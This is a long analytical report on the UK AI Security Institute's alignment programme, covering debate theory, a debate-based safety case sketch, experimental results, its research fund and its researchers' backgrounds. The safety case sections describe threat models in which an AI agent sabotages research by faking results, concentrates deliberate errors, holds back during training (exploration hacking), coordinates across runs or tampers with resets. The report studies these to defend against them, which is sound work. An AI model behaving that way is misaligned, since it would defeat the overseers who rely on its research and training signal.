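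Bob no longer has to find the error. In the example with 100 steps, he can say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each step is then 99% likely to be true, but the claim as a whole is certainly false. Alice has to bet against these numbers. If she picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing. To come out ahead, she would have to know more than Bob about where the error is.

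But Bob could say the same about an honest argument in which all 100 steps are true. Alice would be right to say that 99% is too low, but she would gain only 0.01. The proof therefore needs an assumption about the argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

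If an argument depends on all 100 of its steps, then ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can be enough to overturn the conclusion. Arguments from many pieces of evidence have a lower ρ. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. A critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to remove that majority, so ρ is 4, whether there are 30 studies or 3,000.

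Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d rounds. An honest Alice who can answer all the subclaims in a stable argument can secure an average reward of at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

against any Bob. If Alice instead answers only a share s of the questions correctly, there is a Bob who can hold her average reward to about

s / ρ^(d+1)

while using not much more computing power than she does. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly as often as she can. The second result holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. An unstable argument makes the method less useful, because Alice may lose with a correct answer, but it does not let her win with a wrong one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check the mathematical parts of an argument, which tend to be unstable, and that debate could handle the rest.

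Stability also determines how many debates training requires. If Alice splits each claim into ten and the debate lasts three rounds, a judge who follows a random path has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a single hidden error. With prover-estimator debate and a ρ of 4, a useful training signal requires on the order of 4³, or 64, debates. But if every subclaim must be true, ρ is 10 and the number rises to around 1,000.

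Another limit of the proof is that Bob's computing needs grow exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so Alice has to split a claim into a few parts at a time. The proof also shows only that a good enough Bob exists, not that ordinary training would find him. Nobody could run the procedure that constructs him, because it would need to know the true answers in advance. The guarantee holds only on average, so a judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate.

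An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, the probability of one subclaim given the truth of others. Three researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Texas at Austin found the error and corrected it by using the probability of each subclaim on its own. They are now co-authors, and the July 2026 version contains the correction. By then, AISI had planned a safety case around the protocol.

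### The debate safety case sketch

In May 2025 AISI's Alignment Team began publishing a six-post series on debate. Hilton (2025), in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, describes the team's initial focus as "using scalable oversight to train honest AI systems". The team started with honesty because a deceptive system could hide its other flaws. People could also ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm.

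The team looks for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will produce a system that meets a specification, given enough data, training and model capacity. The team thinks tests on current models are too weak as evidence about much stronger ones, and that a complete mathematical proof of a real system's safety may be too difficult. An asymptotic guarantee is a compromise between the two, but it still needs evidence that the actual training came close enough to the ideal.

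Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work this out for an imaginary AI agent that does research inside an AI company and is slightly better at it than people. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection for, say, 12 hours, which replaces one or two weeks of human work. It then returns something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. The danger is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. A developer would have to defend four main claims:

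- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
- An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
- The error rate stays low while the agent is in use, because debate training continues throughout.
- An agent with so few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first claim fails if the agent holds back during training, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a certain good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Training can only reinforce what a system tries, so the agent could appear to have finished learning while a better strategy remained unused. Buhl and colleagues would need evidence that this had not happened, and they do not know how to get it. One suggestion is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob to beat her. If her reward hardly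 falls, she was probably not holding back.

Prover-estimator debate supports the second claim. Since people cannot check the agent's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal process that follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and has a judge consider each one. They need to show that debate reaches nearly the same answers as this process and that those answers are mostly true. The theory addresses the first point.

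Whether debate produces true answers depends on the people who judge. Their random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but biases that most people share will not. Irving's post on systematic human error assumes that people are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions. The protocol would then check whether errors on those questions could reverse the answer and, if so, report uncertainty. Debaters might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, while the judge sees only one subclaim. Cross-examination would catch this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

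Even if all of this worked, the agent would still make some mistakes. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would get 1,000 out of a million answers wrong. Standard learning theory treats such errors as random, but a capable system might choose which answers to get wrong.

Suppose the million answers are actions that the agent takes over 1,000 runs of 1,000 actions each, and that sabotaging the research takes ten bad actions in one run. If bad actions occurred at random, about one run in nine million would contain ten of them. An agent that could choose when to act badly might take ten bad actions in each of 100 runs and none in the rest, with the same overall error rate.

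To account for this danger in the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much damage as possible and rely on the setting to limit the total damage. The agent can affect the world only through what leaves the datacentre, the reset makes it harder for one run to build on another, and the company uses a paper only if it passes several debates. They admit that copies of the agent might coordinate across runs or interfere with the reset.

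These precautions do not help when a few mistakes are enough to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues expect this of the most dangerous superhuman systems, so the sketch does not cover them. They hope a company could use a weaker system under these precautions to do the research needed to make stronger ones safe. They also say that current techniques are not enough to make a strong alignment argument from the sketch.

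### Experiments with people and language models

Buhl and colleagues reviewed the experiments on debate up to 2025 and found evidence that it improves accuracy when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In a typical task, they debate questions about a long text that only they can read in full. The benefit had not carried over to cases where the judge had nearly the same information but was less capable, which is closer to the problem of supervising a superhuman system. In most of the debates, the debaters also rarely split claims into subclaims, so these debates could not test the part of the theory that matters most for AISI's sketch.

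Several of these experiments compared debate with "consultancy", in which a judge questions a single system that argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sums up studies from 2023 and 2024 in which the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters. The comparison shows that an opponent helps when an adviser may be lying, but not how much more accurate a judge is with a debate than with no advice.

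*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) records what judges believed before the debate. It reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models as judges. People used the debates to correct their views, but results for weaker language models were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%.

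Neither result is strong evidence. If debate had no effect, the chance of a difference at least as large as GPT-5.2's would be 4.4%, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it would be 6.8%. Among 40 experiments, about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The difference between people and models matters more for AISI, because its sketch uses AI systems that imitate human judges to decide most debates. If these AI judges do not learn from a debate as people do, they will reward the wrong answers.

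*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study that compared debate with three other games in which a weaker AI system had to supervise a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate at a given difference in strength, but the success rate fell in all four games as the stronger system improved. This suggests that all four would eventually fail if the stronger system kept improving.

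Current models may not be good enough debaters to test the theory properly. Irving told 80,000 Hours that they can manage only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy falls, whereas people can argue for hours. An obfuscated argument needs many steps, so if none appeared in short debates between language models, that would be weak evidence that the problem has gone away. The strongest evidence on obfuscated arguments still comes from the physics debates of 2019 and 2020, in which all the debaters were human.

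### Whether the work depends on debate

Some alignment researchers do not expect debate to work. One of them said so in a comment on the Alignment Team's plans, but added that the plans led to subproblems whose solutions would be useful anyway. A team member agreed that it was important for some of the ideas not to depend on debate. Buhl and colleagues similarly say that the structure of their sketch should also suit better methods of scalable oversight.

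This defence is most convincing for exploration hacking, because any developer who trains a system with rewards needs to know whether it is holding back, whether or not the training uses debate. Shared human biases are a problem for every method that relies on human judgement, and any company that lets AI systems do its research has to worry about small errors that add up to sabotage.

The theorems about debate are more specialised, but obfuscated arguments also affect other methods that break a hard question into easier ones, including amplification, in which a system combines the answers to many small questions. The work on stability could therefore be useful even if nobody trains a system with prover-estimator debate. It would be much less useful if alignment turned out to depend on reading a model's internal workings, or on trusting how it generalises from its training data, because neither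 approach requires a judge to follow an argument.

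## The view that industry and academia left a gap for a public body

OpenAI researchers invented debate and Google DeepMind researchers developed its theory, so a government institute was not the obvious place to continue the work. AISI argues that companies and universities will not produce enough of the right kinds of safety research in time, and that a public body can get more of it done. AISI and its former chief scientist stated parts of this argument at different times, and the combined argument is fairly strong.

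### The case for a public body

In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* (March 2025), the AI Security Institute (AISI) argued that AI systems were becoming more capable faster than researchers were finding ways to make them safe. It expected each existing kind of protection to stop working at some point. Safeguards against misuse might not stop a model that was trying to get round them, and AISI did not think AI control would work reliably beyond a certain level of capability, because human auditors would no longer be able to cope. More capable systems would need alignment. Tests of current models provide little information about those systems, and theoretical work that takes years has to start before they exist.

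This is a reason for somebody to do the research, but a further argument is needed to show that a government should. Geoffrey Irving gives part of that argument in *Reflections on AISI*. When he left Google DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside an AI company, and he expected to set technical research aside and advise on policy. He now thinks he was wrong. Some work is best done in a company, such as reinforcement learning at full scale or experiments that need complete access to a frontier model's internals. But company researchers easily come to believe that the work they are best placed to do is also the most important. Irving thinks that this tendency, along with cultural preferences and some groupthink, has confined them to a "fairly narrow space" of strategies, which may not be enough.

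Irving is a good witness because he has worked at two of these companies and is describing a bias he once had himself. However, he gives no survey of what companies study, and he was about to start an independent research organisation when he wrote. His argument also supports independent research in general. He says AISI's work is sometimes good because AISI is part of the government, and sometimes just because it is an independent organisation full of talented people, which a charity could also be.

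Universities are independent too, and they employ many of the mathematicians and computer scientists whom AISI wants. But according to AISI, alignment is seldom put to them as a question they can work on. For example, a complexity theorist can try to prove that an honest debater with limited computing power will beat a dishonest one, but cannot do much with a request to make AI systems honest. Pfau's *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* explains how AISI's Alignment Team uses safety cases to break the alignment problem into parts that researchers can test. In March 2025, AISI planned to map the problems in this way and then direct money and effort to them, so that many people in universities and companies could work on them at the same time.

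A public body has the advantage in this role that it does not have to sell a model and can pay for work that would benefit every developer. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, had proposed a public AI safety laboratory called Sentinel, partly for a different reason. In the passage quoted in *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, it warned that without such a laboratory Britain might have no meaningful influence over the safe development of AI. It cited Mila, the Montreal institute led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as proof that publicly funded laboratories can do first-rate AI research. But if Mila can do such research, a ministry could also have paid existing institutes to do more of it.

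### What safety regulators research

In other dangerous industries, companies seem to do this kind of work themselves. The operator of a British nuclear power station writes the safety case and the regulator reviews it. An aircraft manufacturer has to show the regulator that its design meets the rules. The company knows its design best, and a regulator that wrote the safety case would be judging its own work. Yet several regulators also employ researchers.

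The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Congress created it in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which broke up the Atomic Energy Commission because that body had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Act gave the NRC a research office to support its licensing decisions. The office pays for experiments and computer models that show how reactors behave in accidents, so that the NRC can check an applicant's claims independently. Companies and the Department of Energy are responsible for designing better reactors.

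Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, has a science division with a large site near Buxton. Its staff set off fires and explosions there to learn how they spread, and examine equipment that failed in accidents. Inspectors need this knowledge to investigate accidents and decide which precautions to require from employers.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a centre in Arkansas that studies how chemicals harm the body. Other FDA laboratories develop ways of testing medical devices, including computer models that manufacturers can use when they apply for approval. The FDA does this research partly because new kinds of product often arrive before anyone has agreed how to test them.

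All three bodies do research mainly to check companies' evidence, understand hazards and improve tests. AISI's testing, attacks on safeguards and safety case templates fit this pattern. The theorems about debate fit it less well, because they are meant to help someone build a safe system.

The nearest precedent for AISI's more theoretical work is probably the Reactor Safety Study, which the Atomic Energy Commission began in 1972 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. Engineers then had no accepted way to estimate the chance of a serious reactor accident. A team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT traced the sequences of equipment failures and human errors that could lead to one and estimated the probability of each. In 1978 a review group appointed by the NRC concluded that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the NRC soon withdrew its endorsement of the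 study's summary. Regulators and operators still use the method.

Here a public body developed a way of assessing safety that the industry had not produced, which is roughly what AISI hopes to do with safety case sketches. The precedent is weaker for AISI's work on debate, because Rasmussen's team analysed reactors that companies had already designed and built, whereas AISI's researchers are helping to design the training method they would like to assess.

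### Research without legal powers

AISI cannot enforce its findings with powers like the NRC's to refuse a licence, the HSE's to stop dangerous work or the FDA's to keep a drug off the market. Critics have argued since its first months that this lack of power matters more than its research.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent organisation that researches data and AI, set out the objection at length in *Safety first?* (2024). It compared AISI's position to testing drugs against standards written by the drug company, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It wanted laws to compel companies to hand over models, training data and documentation, and to let AISI and other regulators block unsafe releases. It also doubted that tests alone could establish safety. A developer can train a model on the test questions, or change the model after the test in ways that undo its safety features.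 A model tested in a laboratory may also behave differently in a product that millions of people use.

The same article called for independent research in the public interest, as a counterweight to research by and for industry. It noted that public institutions in other sectors produce information that regulators use to enforce the law. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore did not object to AISI doing research, but complained that no regulator could use that research to enforce anything. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute said much the same two years later, while crediting AISI with world-class technical capacity.

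Criticism grew in the second half of 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argued that AISI did not provide enough protection because it can advise a developer to reduce a risk but cannot make it do so. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* called for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. That month the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI regained access after 17 days. Taylor (2026) then asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose.

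The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's protections, including the lack of powers to obtain models, require incident reports and halt deployments. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee proposed that ministers decide which risks are acceptable, using technical evidence from AISI, and that a new regulator enforce the limits.

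ControlAI, a campaign group, would instead turn AISI into the regulator. That would connect research directly to enforcement, but it would also create a conflict of interest that the committee's design avoids. If a developer defended its system with a safety case based on debate, AISI would have to judge a method that its own staff helped invent.

The government has replied that results matter more than legal form. In ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, says he would consider compulsory testing before release if it became necessary, but does not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism". By October he was promising to legislate "wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute responded that his announcement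 contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. The safeguards that Andy Burnham proposed at the end of November include a duty to report incidents, but IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes them as proposals for an international agreement that he hopes to reach in November 2027.

A better reply is that the science is still immature. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that Britain may eventually need a regulator for frontier AI, but notes disagreement about when to create one, because safety standards and the understanding of risks are still at an early stage. A regulator with the power to refuse a release has to know what evidence to demand. Nobody can yet say what evidence would be enough for a model that might be deceiving its testers, and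 a new law would not change that.

This reply covers only some of the committee's ten gaps. Better science would help ministers define acceptable risks and help a regulator verify safety claims or decide what a developer must prove before release. Parliament could protect whistleblowers, require incident reports and give AISI a legal right to test models now, without waiting for progress on alignment.

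Research and regulation do compete for money and skilled people. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, well above AISI's annual budget. But AISI cannot give itself legal powers, so the objection is a criticism of ministers and Parliament. It also shows that the gap explanation is incomplete. Britain lacked both safety research and enforceable rules for frontier AI, so a gap alone cannot explain why the government supplied the research, which did not require a new law.

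### The Alignment Project

AISI puts the gap argument into practice through the Alignment Project, its fund for outside alignment research. The UK government announced the fund, with more than £15 million, on 30 July 2025 in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Ministers presented alignment as a way to make people trust AI, while Irving called it one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of the time. The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious, high-risk projects, also joined as British public funders.

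OpenAI and Microsoft joined the coalition in February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the new funding total at more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that the hardest problems needed independent teams to test different assumptions and approaches. This agrees with Irving's argument, but a company announcing a donation is likely to praise its purpose.

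The fund tries to remove several obstacles. It offers researchers between £50,000 and £1 million, and Amazon promised up to £5 million of cloud computing for experiments that universities can rarely afford. Private investors can put money into companies that work on alignment. Members of AISI's Alignment Team help shape the projects and discuss ideas with the researchers, so AISI has a practical reason to keep its own alignment researchers.

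AISI looked for applicants well outside the existing field. The UK government's official call, *The Alignment Project*, invited people from disciplines that might never have considered alignment. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) told users of Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical proofs, that the fund wanted more experts in complexity theory, software verification and the mathematics of how AI systems learn. One user asked why it wanted complexity theory, and Irving sent links to the research agenda. The question shows the difficulty AISI was trying to overcome, because even someone interested in formal proof did not see how complexity theory related to alignment.

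AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects in fields such as mathematics, learning theory and economics. At most 7.5% of applicants succeeded, and the £27 million in funding averages about £450,000 per project. Some grants are much smaller. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that draw on game theory, statistics and physics. Each receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year.

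The number of applications suggests that many researchers were willing to work on alignment but lacked the money. It does not show how much of their research would have happened anyway, or how many of them redescribed existing work to suit a generous new fund. AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000, addresses these questions more directly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants should propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". That is the right test of a gap, although every applicant has an incentive to say their research passes it.

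ARIA, another public body, was also interested in the mathematical side of alignment. It already had an AI safety programme when the fund began, and Nora Ammann, a technical specialist there, hoped it could work with AISI on mathematically rigorous assurances for advanced AI. AISI was therefore adding to work that others had started, and the gap was a shortage of people and money.

In February 2026 the government promised a second round of grants that summer, but there are no results to report. By August the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page stated that applications were closed and that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. This is awkward for the gap argument, because a second round would seem the natural next step if alignment is urgent and short of money and AISI turned away more than 700 applicants.

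Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather AISI did not become a research funder, because they fear it would overstretch the technical staff. They want it to concentrate on work that only it can do, and to do more of its own research on subjects such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. AISI could answer that its researchers are needed to choose and guide good projects, but advising 60 teams leaves them less time for their own work.

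### Whether a gap explains the choice of debate

Buhl and colleagues justify studying debate by the limits of human judgement, not by others' neglect of the topic. That justification would be just as strong if every AI company had a large team working on debate.

AISI's general statements do not single debate out either. In March 2025 the AI Security Institute listed it as one existing method among several, next to formal approaches to interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and guarantees about a model's worst behaviour. It also wanted new methods. Any combination of methods, it said, had to solve three problems:

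- rewarding good behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge
- preventing random errors from forming a pattern that defeats the developers' intentions
- getting an AI system to perform as well as it can when it helps people to supervise other systems.

All three reappear in the debate safety case sketch that AISI published two months later. AISI seems to have based the overview it offered to outside researchers partly on its own work.

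*The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, which introduces the fund's research agenda, warns readers not to treat the space given to a subject as a sign of its importance. It explains that many of the alignment questions are about scalable oversight and debate largely because AISI's teams and their collaborators had concentrated on those areas. It welcomes proposals on other subjects and points applicants to lists of research problems from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the research organisation Redwood Research.

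A gap could still explain the preference for theory. If companies have the advantage in large experiments on frontier models, it makes sense for an outside body to choose work that needs neither the models nor the companies' permission. AISI could have kept working on a proof about debate during the 17 days when it had no early access to American models. A member of the fund's advisory board, quoted by the AI Security Institute, says provable guarantees suit a problem whose solution must withstand optimisation pressure, here from a capable system searching for ways around it.

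Debate is only one theoretical approach. The fund also supports learning theory, which could in principle help predict how a trained system will behave in new situations, and Irving was looking for experts in that field too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published much of the earlier research on debate, so companies had not ignored it. AISI could have used the same argument to justify building the Alignment Team around learning theory instead.

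## The view that recruits brought their research programmes with them

Geoffrey Irving, who led AISI's alignment research, had proposed debate years before the institute existed, which may explain why AISI built its team around debate rather than learning theory. Researchers tend to continue the work they know, and a new organisation with few fixed plans gives them room to do so. Irving's accounts of his career support much of this explanation, but they also contain some of the best evidence against it, because he says he took the job expecting to leave such research behind.

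### From theorem proving to debate

Irving came to machine learning from computational physics and geometry. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* lists a doctorate in computer science from Stanford, jobs at Pixar and Weta Digital, and screen credits on *Ratatouille* and *WALL•E*. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, he recalls that he disliked statistics as a student and preferred subjects with exact theory, such as programming languages and theorem proving. By about 2013 he had decided that even these subjects needed more than theory, because proving a theorem takes a feel for which step to try next. In 2014 he and a colleague tried to build autocorrect for computer code. Their start-up failed, and in 2015 he joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, to learn machine learning properly.

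At Google Brain he worked on neural networks that prove theorems. He knew about AI safety but saw no good way to approach it, so he chose verification, which uses proofs to make software more secure. A neural network can find a proof by any method, however obscure, because a simple program can check the result. Debate was meant to give human judges a similar advantage.

Irving moved to OpenAI in 2017. He told 80,000 Hours that Paul Christiano was already writing down alignment schemes that used language to break hard questions into easier ones. He credits Christiano and Dario Amodei with much of the early thinking about safety that people now associate with him. By his own account, he added an intuition from complexity theory about how a weak computer can check the work of a stronger one. The 2018 debate paper by all three drew on Christiano's schemes and Irving's intuition, so the research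 programme that Irving later took to AISI was partly the work of others.

Two other parts of that programme date from his years at OpenAI. He and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers should test debate on people before AI systems were good enough to take part. He also hired Beth Barnes, whose experiments with human debaters uncovered the problem of obfuscated arguments.

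Irving's preference for theory also comes from a disagreement with Amodei. In 2018 or 2019, Amodei argued to him that a model trained on good behaviour would continue to behave well as developers scaled it up. Irving expected a sharp change once models passed human ability, because none of the training data would come from that range. Later, at DeepMind, he worked on Sparrow, a chatbot trained to answer factual questions without being racist. When its developers then trained it to write poetry, it readily produced racist poems. Irving cites this to explain why he trusts generalisation less than many researchers at AI companies do. A researcher who expects good behaviour to carry over to more capable models, as Amodei did, has much less need for an asymptotic guarantee.

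Debate received little public attention for several years. When the host of AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) asked what had happened to it, Irving, who by then led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, replied, "I'm still doing that stuff. I'm building up towards it." He said he wanted a method for people and machines to discuss a problem and reach answers that people would still endorse after reflection. The paper on doubly-efficient debate appeared in November 2023, and he signed on with AISI the next month.

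Much of this research reappeared at AISI. Jonah Brown-Cohen, first author of the 2023 paper, was also first author of the 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate. Irving published two posts on debate within ten days in June 2025, and in August he posted the Alignment Project's research questions in cognitive science, which return to the subject of his article with Askell. The fund's search for experts in software verification is connected to Irving's work at Google Brain. He had kept up that interest, and spent part of the four months between signing and starting work "formalising interval arithmetic", according to *Reflections on AISI*.

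But Irving could have brought other research with him. Resolution, the organisation he co-founded in 2026, credits him with an important early role in training models on human feedback, which is now the main alignment technique, and with leading the teams that built DeepMind's first large language models. AISI did not build a research team around either subject. Both depend on large-scale training, which companies can do far more easily than a ministry. The gap that companies had left therefore helps to explain which of his research programmes he could pursue in government.

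### The whiteboard

When Irving was deciding whether to join AISI, nearly all of its technical work was evaluations. In *Why I joined AISI*, he describes a meeting in which he asked what he would work on if evaluations were already covered. Someone replied, "What do you think?" Irving wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard and concluded that there was plenty to do.

Irving's story is the most direct evidence that a recruit helped to set the agenda. If AISI had wanted him for a defined project, someone in the room could have named it. However, the question he got back was only "one of the responses", and he does not say what the others were. Answering a candidate's question with another question is also a common way to interest them, so the people who asked may have had their own list. Irving does not say what he wrote, which could have included debate, safety cases, both or neither.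 He told the story in an article encouraging other researchers to apply, which gave him a reason to emphasise how much freedom he had.

His other statements make it unlikely that he arrived planning to continue his research on debate. He told 80,000 Hours that policy was the main reason he first joined. *Why I joined AISI* describes his new job as "technical work motivated by policy", meant to inform governments about AI and help society coordinate on reducing the risks. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly and that governments could help create more time. He had also been uncomfortable doing safety work in companies, where it makes AI safer but also speeds up AI development. Within days of his arrival, officials asked him to check the technical details of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024.

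The list on the whiteboard is hard to reconcile with the plan to set aside technical safety research, though the list may have consisted of technical questions that mattered to policy. Irving's memory may also have simplified events, since he had been in the job for two years when he wrote about giving up research. Both accounts suggest that he had considerable freedom, but not that he made research on debate a condition of joining.

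Safety cases, which he was not previously known for, then took up about 80% of his technical advising. The method came from other industries, and academics had begun to apply it to frontier AI before he started at AISI. If recruits simply continued their old research, AISI's first large conceptual programme should have been about debate.

Safety cases did lead back to debate, though, because Irving's research on them extended to models strong enough for misalignment to matter. For those models, somebody had to propose a training method that might make them honest, and Irving had spent much of the previous seven years on one such method, debate. AISI published the safety case sketch based on it in May 2025, 13 months after he started there.

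Work on safety cases probably showed the need for an argument about alignment, and he used the approach he knew best. Nothing he has said supports the suspicion that he used safety cases to get debate into the institute. If so, his past would explain the choice of debate much better than the interest in safety cases, and it would do little to explain why AISI studies how to make AI safe.

Even the choice of debate partly reflected AISI's place in government. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that the Alignment Team concentrated on honesty because it considered this the most important part of the problem for AISI to work on, and also one suited to a government body. Deciding what values an AI system should have would be more delicate for civil servants.

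### Hilton, Buhl and Pfau

If the explanation applied to AISI's researchers generally, the people who joined Irving should also have brought programmes that AISI then adopted. The three who wrote the debate safety case sketch with him have different histories.

Hilton, who became AISI's head of alignment, lists earlier jobs at 80,000 Hours, the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the Department for International Trade. 80,000 Hours is a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. In 2022 it published his long introduction to the risk of an AI-related catastrophe, so he cared about the problem well before AISI existed. But his Alignment Forum posts begin around October 2024, six months after Irving started, and the later ones are about AISI's work on control, debate and the Alignment Project. He seems to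 have joined with knowledge of government and a belief that the problem was urgent, then adopted the methods already in use at the institute.

Marie Buhl had published on safety cases before she worked at AISI. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which she and colleagues wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI in October 2024, recommended that governments conduct or support research on the method, as AISI was already doing. AISI had announced its safety-case programme that August, and the paper cites Irving as its example of government interest, so the order of events does not suggest that she introduced the idea. AISI appears to have found someone who was already good at what it wanted to do. She co-authored its cyber template in November 2024 and was the first author of its debate sketch by May 2025.

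Jacob Pfau came from academic machine learning. In April 2024, while at New York University, he published *Let's Think Dot by Dot* with William Merrill and Samuel Bowman. They showed that a language model could solve some problems by writing meaningless dots in place of its usual written reasoning, which means that the visible text may reveal nothing about the computation. The paper combines complexity theory with a worry about supervising AI, so Pfau's interests were close to Irving's. Bowman's research group had also run experiments on debate, but this paper is not about debate, and Pfau seems to have turned to the theory of debate at AISI.

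On this evidence, Irving is the only one of the four who brought debate with him. The others had relevant skills or beliefs and joined a programme that he had helped to shape. This is still influence, perhaps of a stronger kind, because a research director also affects whom an organisation attracts. When Irving left, Pfau, Alex Holness-Tofts and other members of the Alignment Team went with him to Resolution, where debate remains one of several lines of research.

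### The other research directors

In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced the appointments of Irving and Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford. Summerfield studies how people learn and make decisions, and he had worked with DeepMind since its early days. AISI hired him to lead its work on AI's effects on society. By 2026 that work included randomised trials and surveys on how well AI systems persuade people and how far people rely on them emotionally, both natural subjects for someone with his training.

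Summerfield's case fits the explanation only in part. Hogarth's report lists societal impacts as one of four areas of testing, alongside misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards, and says that Summerfield was joining to lead that work. AISI had a position to fill and found a suitable scientist, whereas it seems to have left Irving's role more open.

Yarin Gal, an associate professor at Oxford, was already a research director when the other two arrived. He is best known for research on uncertainty in neural networks, particularly how a model can indicate that it does not know an answer. The subject is relevant to safety, so if directors' earlier work determined AISI's agenda, one might expect a team for it. AISI has teams for biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, control, alignment and human influence, among others, but none for uncertainty. Gal's senior appointment was evidently not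 enough to turn his speciality into a programme, although he may have had less time or a different kind of task, and a director can influence research without founding a team in his own field.

Two early recruits left before they could have much effect. David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, helped set up the taskforce and then returned to research and advocacy. AISI had announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director in October 2023, but by February it had agreed to work with her in other ways. She had led a machine learning ethics team at Twitter, and AISI might have done more on discrimination and similar harms if she had stayed. Hogarth attributed her departure partly to her other projects. He also wrote that AISI had spent the months after the Bletchley summit concentrating on "a core research and engineering roadmap" and finding the right people for it. This suggests that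 AISI at least sometimes chose people to suit its plans.

### Effective altruism and the 2023 taskforce

Critics argued more broadly in 2023 that a small community with shared beliefs about AI had gained influence over British policy, and that the research followed from those beliefs. Many people in effective altruism think advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, and the movement's donors have paid for much of the research on that danger.

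*Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a report by the campaign group The Citizens, described the Frontier AI Taskforce as "riddled with conflicts of interest" and said that several of its members were followers of effective altruism. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) focused on Christiano, Irving's co-author on the debate paper, who had a role in the taskforce and later joined its American counterpart. It reported that he had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, and was living with its executive director when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he then worked. His research organisation was also a partner for the summit. The newspaper asked the department whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and got no answer.

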